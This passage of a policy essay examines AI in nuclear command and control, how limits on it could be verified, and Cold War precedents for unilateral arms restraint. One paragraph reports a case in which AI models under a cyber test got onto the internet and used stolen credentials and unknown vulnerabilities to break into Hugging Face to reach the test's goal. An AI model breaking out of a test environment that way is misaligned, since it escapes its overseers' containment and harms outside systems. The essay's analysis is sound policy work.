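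The rules explain part of the escalation. After each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the more extreme action, so a player that made a concession lost ground. A large enough lead won the game. Payne's prompts also described one leader as anxious to avoid looking weak and the other as prone to dramatic gestures. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. No people played the game for comparison. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings, and newer versions have since replaced the models he tested.

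Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Framing also mattered a great deal in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Launching was always the best move in that game, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a launch in reality.

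Software that predicts an adversary's behavior could introduce a different bias. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varied the country that each model represented. All the models except Claude chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when they acted for North Korea, and most chose them least often for the United States. An American planner using such a model might expect a rival to escalate where the same model would predict US restraint. That expectation could sometimes be correct, but the planner would need to know whether it came from evidence about the rival or from a tendency of the model. League and Dawson ran a wargame with AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

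The United States could limit the software that advises its leaders while threatening retaliation as firmly as before. This differs from GPT-5.2's restraint in the simulations, where it held back in its use of force and its rivals learned to expect this and took its territory. An opponent of US restraint could cite those defeats, and Payne compares them to realist theories of international relations, which predict that states will exploit a rival's restraint. The simulations give the United States a reason to be cautious about using language models as crisis advisers, but they provide no evidence about the different kind of model that classifies heat signatures from missile launches.

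### Conventional forces and the search for launchers and submarines

A rival's use of AI matters most in conventional war. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. American and Israeli forces used AI to analyze their own units and possible targets, then assign the strikes. Iran used it to track and target ships and helicopters. A military that did this work by hand would be at a serious disadvantage against one that used AI. Both *a* and *b* are probably larger than *c* here, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the United States has good reason not to give up AI targeting unilaterally.

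The Pentagon's priorities fit this reasoning. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Nuclear uses are a lower priority, although work continues on areas such as cybersecurity for NC3.

Little of the advantage in conventional targeting carries over to nuclear planning. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear weapons are designed for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Militaries do not expect to use them in rapid cycles against moving targets for weeks or months. So *b* is probably small for nuclear planning, even if it is large for conventional targeting.

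People may also overestimate *b* because they see AI as a race with only one winner. AI Frontiers notes that policymakers tend to treat falling behind in AI as total defeat, yet China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads. A state with a secure second-strike capability does not need to match its rival in every technology.

That security depends on an enemy being unable to find the weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that other researchers have considered whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible by tracking nuclear-armed submarines and other delivery systems. Suppose ten American missile submarines are at sea and an enemy has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy finds all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If each chance rises to 90 percent, it finds all ten about 35 percent of the time. The chances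 may not be independent, because a new sensor that exposed one submarine would probably expose others too. The enemy would also have to destroy all ten almost simultaneously.

ChinaTalk lists transparent oceans, where submarines would be easy to detect, among the possible effects of future AI. If rivals did learn to track American submarines, the United States could respond with quieter boats, decoys, different patrol routes or more bombers on alert, but using AI in a missile-warning center would not make the submarines harder to find.

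The loss of secure submarines would still affect nuclear command indirectly. The United States would depend more on its silo-based missiles and might feel greater pressure to launch them before an attack destroyed them. Faster warning would become more valuable, so *b* for warning would rise and could exceed *c*. This is the strongest reason to think that rival AI outside nuclear command could weaken the case for American restraint inside it. But it depends on a capability nobody has publicly demonstrated, and greater reliance on launch on warning would also make every false alarm more dangerous.

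Russian and Chinese strategists already worry about American tracking of their mobile launchers. If AI gave the United States a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be below 1 percent. But American missile defenses might stop the missiles from those five, so a Russian or Chinese commander might still prefer to launch on warning. A false alarm would then be more likely to lead to an attack on the United States.

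### Building first in order to bargain

The prisoner's dilemma supports one argument for building AI systems before negotiating about them. With *a* and *b* at 5, if only the rival integrates AI, it gets 2 and has no reason to accept an agreement that gives it 0. If the United States also integrates AI, the rival gets −6, so the agreement would leave it 6 better off. On this view, the United States gives up its best means of persuading Russia or China to accept limits when it holds back.

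This argument is a reconstruction based on an analogy with Cold War missiles, and it is not Edelman's or McGuire's. Edelman argues that better NC3 would deter an attack, while McGuire argues that AI would improve warning and detection. Either benefit would be a reason to keep the new systems rather than trade them away.

The usual precedent is NATO's response in December 1979 to the Soviet deployment of the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, beginning in 1983, while offering to negotiate limits. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up these classes of missile entirely, and Moscow refused. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

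Negotiations resumed in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Supporters of building first can reasonably argue that Moscow gave up the SS-20 only after NATO had deployed missiles it could trade for it.

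But Gorbachev also took power in 1985, and he wanted to reduce the burden of military competition. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that an agreement on these missiles wait for limits on American missile defense. One case cannot show whether the American missiles would have produced the treaty under a different Soviet leader, or whether Gorbachev would have signed a similar one without them.

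Building first also creates risks while the bargaining continues. Four years passed between the first American missile deployments and the treaty, and the Able Archer scare came in the same month as those deployments. In the false-alarm example, even officers who catch 99 of every 100 false alarms would have about a 4 percent chance of letting one through in four years. The United States would accept that risk from the first day for an agreement it might never get.

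AI is also harder to trade away than a missile. Inspectors could count Pershing IIs and watch crews destroy them, but verifying that a military has given up software is much harder because it can keep a copy. And the United States would have little reason to give up an AI warning system that reduced false alarms.

The bargaining argument works only if *a* is greater than *c*, because only then does a rival gain by integrating alone. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 2, a rival that integrates alone gets −2 and would do better to stop. It needs convincing evidence about accidents, which an American deployment would not provide. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 5, the rival would also prefer mutual restraint, but it has to believe that the United States will hold back, and an American deployment would destroy that belief.

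The argument is therefore more persuasive for conventional targeting and for systems that track launchers and submarines. The United States is already developing AI for conventional war, so it could offer limits there without first putting AI into nuclear decision support or launch authority. It could also make the offer before its systems are finished, as NATO did in 1979 when it offered to negotiate four years before the first new missile arrived. CNAS similarly recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space defenses while pursuing risk-reduction measures with China and Russia.

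## What a limit could cover and how it could be checked

If the United States offered to limit AI in nuclear command, Russia or China would want to know what the limit covered and how they could check it. Missile treaties dealt with physical objects. Satellites photographed silos and submarines in port, and New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors took measurements where appearances could mislead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

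### Why software is harder to check

Satellites cannot count software, and a server that sorts missile warnings looks like one that forecasts the weather. A military can also copy or replace a program within hours, so an inspector who finds an old rule-based program at a warning center cannot know whether a trained model will be running there the next day.

A thorough inspection would also expose secrets. Inspectors judging a warning model would want to see the model itself, its training data and the sensor readings it receives. A rival with that information could work out which launches the sensors miss, or how to fake a launch. Even full access might not settle disputes about what the model would do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for tracing how a neural network reaches its outputs are still too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

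Some techniques would allow partial checks. Inspectors could record the cryptographic hash of a model's file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A matching hash on a later visit would show that the file was the same without revealing its contents. But it would not show that the military used that file, or that no other model was running elsewhere. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) mentions a debate about regulating computing power and data centers as proxies for AI. That might catch the largest models, but a program that classifies heat signatures could probably run on a few ordinary servers.

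### Two countries that both promise human control

Two countries could each promise that a human will confirm every missile alert before it reaches the national leader, but carry it out differently. In one, the duty officer has six minutes, sees the satellite and radar data separately, knows how often the model has been wrong, and can reject the alert without asking anyone. In the other, the officer sees a message that the model has confirmed an attack and has 20 seconds to press a button. To reject the alert, that officer has to overrule the system and explain why to a superior.

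Both governments could truthfully say that a human was in control, even if their risks of letting a false alarm through were very different. In the earlier invented example of one false alarm a year, officers who caught 99 of every 100 had about a 10 percent chance of letting at least one through in ten years. If the officer with six minutes does as well but the officer with 20 seconds catches only half, the chance for the second officer's country is over 99 percent.

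The time may be too short even without AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, an October 2025 study for SIPRI by Su, Wan and colleagues, cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, in the conflict with India that May, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

The same study describes a more useful account of control, from a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous conventional weapons. In that account, operators should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to exercise judgment, change a mission, or switch the system off. Based on this account, states could require a minimum review time for missile warnings, access to data the model has not processed, and authority to reject an alert. They could also plant false alarms in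 drills and require officers to catch a set share of them.

Drills would also have to include realistic attacks, because officers can trust software too little as well as too much. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines, and discounted the AI tools' output. An officer who rejected every alert would get a perfect score in a drill made up only of false alarms, but would miss a real attack.

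### A launch declaration and a shared definition

Two recent sources, the SIPRI study and Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), contain most of the limits that governments could consider. The Brookings publication is a pair of proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both belong to an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

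A declaration that only humans may order a nuclear launch is the easiest limit to accept. Jiang wants this to be an explicit red line, and Xi and Biden came close to one in 2024. The United States would give up almost nothing, since this is already its policy. Outsiders could read a country's doctrine and watch whether launch crews still take part in exercises, though they could not inspect every computer. In an interview for the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Greitens asked whether such commitments might be temporary and tactical, given how hard it is to verify any use of AI in nuclear command.

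But a state would gain little by breaking this promise in secret. An automated threat frightens an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that wanted to use one for coercion would have to break its promise openly. A state that feared a strike on its leaders could rely on a crew in a bunker to retaliate, as the Soviet Union reportedly did.

Su and colleagues suggest going further, with an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is operating yet. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads, or states could evade it by calling a weapon conventional. Russia would have to abandon or redesign Poseidon, a much bigger concession than a declaration about launch orders. Other countries might observe Poseidon's tests and the submarines that carry it, but not how autonomous it is.

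A shared definition of human control would also require more of countries than a declaration would. A country whose officers had 20 seconds to confirm an alert would have to change its procedures, and might lose minutes it considered essential. Jiang wants such a definition because otherwise two countries could use identical words to justify different levels of autonomy. His policy brief, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, says that defining meaningful human control in practice will take more research on actual military uses of AI. According to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have already had to build parallel glossaries to understand each other.

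Governments disagree more than the experts do. Su and colleagues report that in UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Russia called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Britain said the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The Pentagon's rule for such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a lower standard than the American promise on nuclear weapons. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself because they fear it could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

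If states agreed on a definition, they could compare written procedures and share some drill results, but they could not watch an officer handle a real alert. A state that cheated would save a few minutes in a crisis but run a higher risk of acting on a false alarm.

### Cyberattacks, a hotline and exchanges on testing

Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, a rule that would still allow a general to order such an attack. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and add protections for energy, finance and health care.

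Both countries would give up some speed, since an AI agent could strike as soon as it found a way in. Su and colleagues expect AI to strengthen cyber operations against nuclear command before a launch. But a government planning such an operation would probably want to choose the moment itself, because the victim might respond with nuclear weapons. It would therefore gain little by secretly letting software decide when to strike.

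It is hard to tell whether anyone has broken the rule. A country might discover an intrusion without learning who was behind it or whether a person had ordered it. A third party might also attack to provoke a conflict, a danger identified in a joint study by American and Chinese experts for the Carnegie Endowment (2021) and summarized by Su and colleagues. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a civilian case from July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test got onto the internet. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, an online AI platform, to achieve the test's objective. If an American military agent broke into a Chinese warning network in the same way, Washington would struggle to prove that it had not ordered the attack.

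Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents would let Washington explain an incident. It is an easier step than the cyber rule because neither side would have to stop doing anything. Test calls would show whether the line worked. A state could abuse the hotline by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would still have to defend its networks during a call.

A new line would probably not help much. The United States and China already have a military crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that Chinese officials avoid communicating until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Jiang himself warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A phone call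 could not stop that unless both countries also programmed their cyber defenses to wait before striking back.

Moscow and Washington have had more success. Their hotline dates from 1963, and War on the Rocks (2026) reports that the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2013 the two countries extended their crisis links to cyber incidents.

Exchanges on testing and safeguards would require states to share information they now keep secret. States could begin by discussing methods, such as how long a model must run alongside the old system before officers rely on it, and who can shut it down. Su and colleagues say nuclear states have cooperated on safety before, and cite permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. They also suggest that any new review of nuclear fail-safes, like the one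 the United States began in 2022, should cover failures of AI models.

Each side could study what the other shared but could not confirm that it described the real system. A cheater might hide a weakness or overstate its software's reliability without gaining much militarily. Sharing too much is a greater danger, because a list of cases where a model fails would help an enemy deceive it.

### Separating launch systems and limiting dual-use ones

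Physical separation would mean that the computers that carry launch orders had no connection to the networks that use AI for analysis. Checking this limit would be the most like inspecting missiles, because inspectors could look at cables without reading any code. But they would have to enter command bunkers whose layout would be useful to an attacker, and someone could connect a cable after they left.

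Separation would also conflict with current US plans. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy uses AI to combine information from across the armed forces. According to Fujimoto and Benz, one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3, and the United States would have to give up part of that integration. A country that secretly kept a connection might transmit orders somewhat faster, but the gain would be small because software can already compose an authenticated message very quickly.

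A gap between networks isn't complete protection either. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's centrifuges even though the systems were cut off from outside networks. People can also carry errors across the gap, as when an officer reads a model's mistaken conclusion on one screen and repeats it by telephone to the command center. Separation makes it harder for software to launch a missile, but the software can still mislead the people who are able to launch one.

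Limits on dual-use systems would be the hardest to agree on. A ban on AI in satellites or submarine-hunting drones would take away conventional advantages that both sides value highly, and a state that cheated might learn to find its rival's deterrent. Su and colleagues think blanket bans are unlikely for this reason. They suggest limiting behavior instead, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). They also mention a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

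The activities a limit could cover include a 2023 plan by Australia, Britain and the United States to test AI on sonar data for tracking Chinese submarines, and China's use of the Taijing-4 03 satellite to photograph an American naval base. Other countries can sometimes observe such activities even when they cannot inspect the software. But states could not obey a rule to keep drones away from missile submarines without knowing where the submarines were. They would have to agree on areas of sea that drones may not enter, and each state would reveal something about where its submarines patrol.

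### Confidence-building instead of arms control

War on the Rocks argues that the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not restrict either country's AI, do not change the balance of power and include no means of verification or enforcement. It says they should be judged by whether they reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Fujimoto and Benz similarly think it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because the technology could change substantially during a negotiation. CNAS (2026) makes a political case for modest steps, which could prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation".

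This description fits hotlines and exchanges on testing well, but it fits a launch declaration or Sisson's cyber rule less well because those restrict what a state may do, even if nobody can verify them. Wehsener and colleagues nevertheless count promises to renounce or limit AI in certain weapons as confidence-building measures. The label matters less than what a government does with the promise. A hotline can be useful even to a country that distrusts everything it hears on it, while a promise not to hunt submarines with AI is useful only if the other side keeps it.

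### Russia's compliance record

Russia has violated or abandoned agreements that were much easier to check than any limit on software. In 2014 the United States publicly accused it of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation and said the United States was violating the treaty with missile defense launchers in Romania. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

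Washington made its accusation years after the tests began in the late 2000s, even though a missile has to be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it. A military can test a warning model indoors, so the United States might never find out if Russia cheated on a limit on such models.

Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 was different because Russia announced it. Russia refused inspections and stopped sharing data, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The State Department later said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but that the department could not be sure. Also in 2023, Russia said it would stop providing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. Russia is evidently no less willing to stop complying with voluntary measures than with treaties.

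This record is a strong argument against any unverified limit that would leave the United States exposed if Russia cheated, such as an agreement not to track submarines with AI. The record matters much less where a cheater would gain little or endanger itself. By the reasoning of the two-state game, even if Russia secretly automated its launch system, the United States would have no reason to do the same, so it can sign a declaration on launch authority without trusting Russia to comply.

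Unverified promises bind the United States more tightly than Russia or China, because its press and Congress are more likely to expose a violation. That is a reason to sign only promises the United States would want to keep even if the other side broke them. According to War on the Rocks, once states share expectations about behavior, departures from them can provide early warning. This applies to departures other states can see, such as an unanswered hotline call or a canceled exchange, but not to a secret change to an AI model.

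Russia's violations are also poor evidence about China, which was never a party to the INF Treaty or New START. The calls China left unanswered in 2023 are more relevant to whether a hotline would work.

### What reported integration changes

Russian and Chinese use of AI in sensors and weapons does not make a declaration on human control of launch decisions harder to reach, because AI can be put into NC3 in numerous ways that keep people in the decision, as the Jamestown Foundation notes. For the same reason, integration makes a shared definition of human control more urgent. Each new tool could leave the officer with less to decide while the declaration remained literally true. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) therefore calls for governments to discuss the precise degree of human control and to set red lines for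 how much AI they integrate and what type. Setting these limits will become harder once militaries have bought software and trained crews around a particular procedure.

A hotline and a rule on cyberattacks also become more urgent as more AI systems act without waiting for orders, and neither requires a country to remove the AI it has. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Exchanges on testing become more valuable when there are real systems to discuss, but governments will have more to hide.

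Limits on dual-use systems become harder to agree on each time those systems succeed in conventional war, and their use in American targeting in Iran has given all three militaries a reason to refuse such limits. Of the possible limits, physical separation of nuclear and conventional networks depends most on timing. Wehsener and colleagues expect the next generation of NC3 to have closer links to conventional command networks. The United States is replacing much of its analog equipment now, and engineers can keep two networks apart far more cheaply during design than after thousands of users depend on the connection.

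## How one-sided restraint has worked in earlier arms control

A state can adopt a limit alone, even if it cannot verify that its rival would do the same, and see how the rival responds. The United States and the Soviet Union each tried this several times during the Cold War. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) defines such measures as actions, not just words, that a state takes without any written obligation to its rival. The state may hope to reduce tension, draw a matching step, or spend less on its forces without becoming less secure.

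### Why a rival might respond

Giving something up can convince a rival that a government is sincere, because a government preparing for war would be less willing to do so. But the rival has to believe that the government made a real sacrifice. Between 1953 and 1961, Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that a weak economy had forced on him, and it offered nothing in return. Khrushchev publicly abandoned his latest round of cuts in 1961, when President John F. Kennedy called up reserves and sought more missiles during the Berlin crisis.

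The case for American restraint on AI holds that keeping machines out of launch decisions serves America's own interests. If so, Russia and China learn little about American intentions from it, because an aggressive state would have reason to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of peaceful states and 80 percent of aggressive ones would make a certain pledge. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the pledge should barely change a rival's opinion. A step that requires a real sacrifice, and that 60 percent of peaceful states but only 10 percent of aggressive ones would take, has a ratio of 6 and should change that opinion much more.

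Restraint can still work by taking away the rival's excuse for not following. When the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in March 1958, the United States found it hard to justify continuing its own tests. President Dwight Eisenhower had complained four years earlier that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better warheads were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Both remarks appear in records published in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Other governments add to this pressure if they adopt the same limit, because the state that refuses then has to explain itself to all of them.

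Restraint can also help people in the rival country who already want limits. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. The Reagan administration still tested one in 1985, but the following year Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing. It kept some version of this restriction until 1995. Congress could overrule the Pentagon, but no legislature in Moscow or Beijing could overrule Putin or Xi, so American restraint would have to persuade the leaders themselves or the specialists who advise them. That can take a long time. Bunn and Holloway suggest that Khrushchev's fruitless troop cuts may have helped to convince younger Soviet analysts that unilateral steps could end the Cold War, but those analysts had no chance to try until the late 1980s.

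### Osgood's method

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, turned these ideas into a procedure around 1960. He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. He thought that each side in an arms race frightens the other into doing more, and that the same process could run in reverse.

A government that follows GRIT starts with small steps that leave its ability to retaliate intact. It announces each step beforehand as part of a wider effort to reduce tension and invites the rival to respond, but lets the rival choose how. It then carries out the step on schedule, in a way the rival can see, even if the rival has promised nothing. A suspicious rival may see a single concession as a trick, so the government keeps taking steps for a while without a response, varying what kind they are and where it takes them. When the rival does respond, the next step can be larger. If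 the rival never responds, the government can reverse its steps without major harm to its security, as the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains.

Osgood had a different rule for a rival that exploits a concession. The government should firmly resist that move, but only far enough to restore the earlier position, and then resume its initiatives. If one side withdrew its patrols from a border zone and the other moved troops in, the first side would force those troops out, stop at the old line, and try its next step somewhere else.

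In October 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, Osgood was still recommending the approach to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), one possible step was to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

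Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two other strategies, using removal of warheads from missiles as their example.

| Strategy | Opening move | If the rival does nothing | If the rival exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Remove 50 warheads, promise more and invite a similar step | Continue for a while | Probably pull back or retaliate |
| Tit-for-tat | Remove 50 warheads and ask for nothing | Stop and wait | Retaliate |
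| Conditional reciprocity | Offer to remove 100 if the rival removes 100 | Withdraw the offer | Withdraw or retaliate |

They find that conditional reciprocity worked best between Washington and Moscow. They also cite quantitative studies in which GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single gesture with no request attached could not overcome the inertia of the other side's bureaucracy. But the form of conditional offers may matter less than it seems. In most of the cases where cooperation followed, the two sides had talked beforehand, so the government making the offer may already have known its rival was willing.

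### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing, but reserved the right to resume if the West kept testing. Eisenhower responded almost five months later, on 22 August. He offered to stop US tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and proposed that talks on a permanent ban open on 31 October. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October before the pause began.

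Under the moratorium, each side gave up the chance to improve its warheads. At first the United States seemed to lose little by this. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had advised in March 1958 that the country would probably be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, and a freeze would preserve that lead. But by 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security.

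No inspectors verified the pause in testing. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides had agreed on what 170 control posts could pick up: explosions in the atmosphere of one kiloton or more, and nine in ten of those underground if they reached five kilotons. The governments never agreed on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. American data then suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but it kept the work so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

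France, which had not joined the testing moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military, resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and cited the French tests as a reason. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The moratorium had kept both from testing for almost three years, but it set no rules for leaving, and the Soviet Union had time to prepare its tests while the United States was still negotiating.

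### Kennedy's test pause and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet Union paused its own tests and accepted in principle a ban on all but underground explosions, which Khrushchev had rejected until late that spring. The two governments agreed on a hotline in less than ten days. They and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

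Kennedy gave up little by halting atmospheric tests, because the United States had carried out a large series of them the year before and could continue testing underground. The halt probably helped bring about the treaty, and the Belfer Center credits it with leading there directly. But secret messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had already prepared the way, and both leaders had other reasons to want an agreement. Kennedy wanted to put pressure on China, which was close to testing a bomb, and Khrushchev worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany.

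The treaty also avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked a complete ban. American officials had wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors there, and later thought that eight or ten would do. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. If a country held five secret tests, inspectors choosing tremors at random would miss all five about a third of the time with 20 inspections, and about 86 percent of the time with three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Atmospheric tests spread fallout that other countries could collect beyond Soviet borders, so a ban on them needed no inspections.

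Underground testing then became routine, and the arms race went on. The treaty allows underground explosions only if the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Some American and Soviet tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) indicate that the two governments avoided publicly criticizing each other over possible breaches. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980.

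More restraint followed at first. Russia Matters describes cuts in military spending and in the production of material for warheads, which each side announced without detailed negotiation. The Soviet Union also withdrew about 20,000 troops from East Germany, and the United States withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany. This restraint ended as distrust grew, partly because Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964 and partly because the United States escalated the war in Vietnam the following year.

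### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and added toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile, though it continued defensive research. Nixon asked for nothing specific in return, but he endorsed a British draft treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed separating them until March 1971, 16 months after Nixon's first announcement. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Article I bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.

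Accounts differ on how much Nixon gave up by renouncing biological weapons. He argued that their effects were unpredictable and might be impossible to control. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it had an interest in discouraging a weapon that poorer countries could afford. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that the American program had just succeeded after 25 years of work, so the weapons were probably usable, even if the United States had better ones.

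The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret program, much of it under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992.

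The Soviet biological weapons program began before Nixon's decision and continued after it. American restraint also failed as a signal. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. The United States had given up a real arsenal, but the people it most needed to convince dismissed this because they could not see inside the remaining laboratories.

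### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Under these pledges, now called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the two countries brought home thousands of weapons, including those Moscow had kept in the non-Russian Soviet republics.

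Many of these weapons had lost their purpose. Short-range American missiles in Germany could reach little except countries that had recently become friendly. Washington feared that warheads would go missing if the Soviet Union broke up, and Moscow had the same reason to collect them.

Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals. Negotiating rules for counting thousands of small warheads could have taken years, and the Soviet Union lasted less than three months after Gorbachev's reply. The lack of rules has since become a problem, as American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia has not fully kept its promises, and Russia has not released the data that would show whether it has. Gorbachev promised to eliminate the nuclear warheads of tactical missiles, yet Russia's Iskander missile can carry a nuclear warhead.

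### The pledge on anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed its defunct satellite Cosmos 1408 with a missile launched from Earth. The debris forced the International Space Station to take evasive action several times (*3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests*, 2023). On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles, known as direct-ascent weapons.

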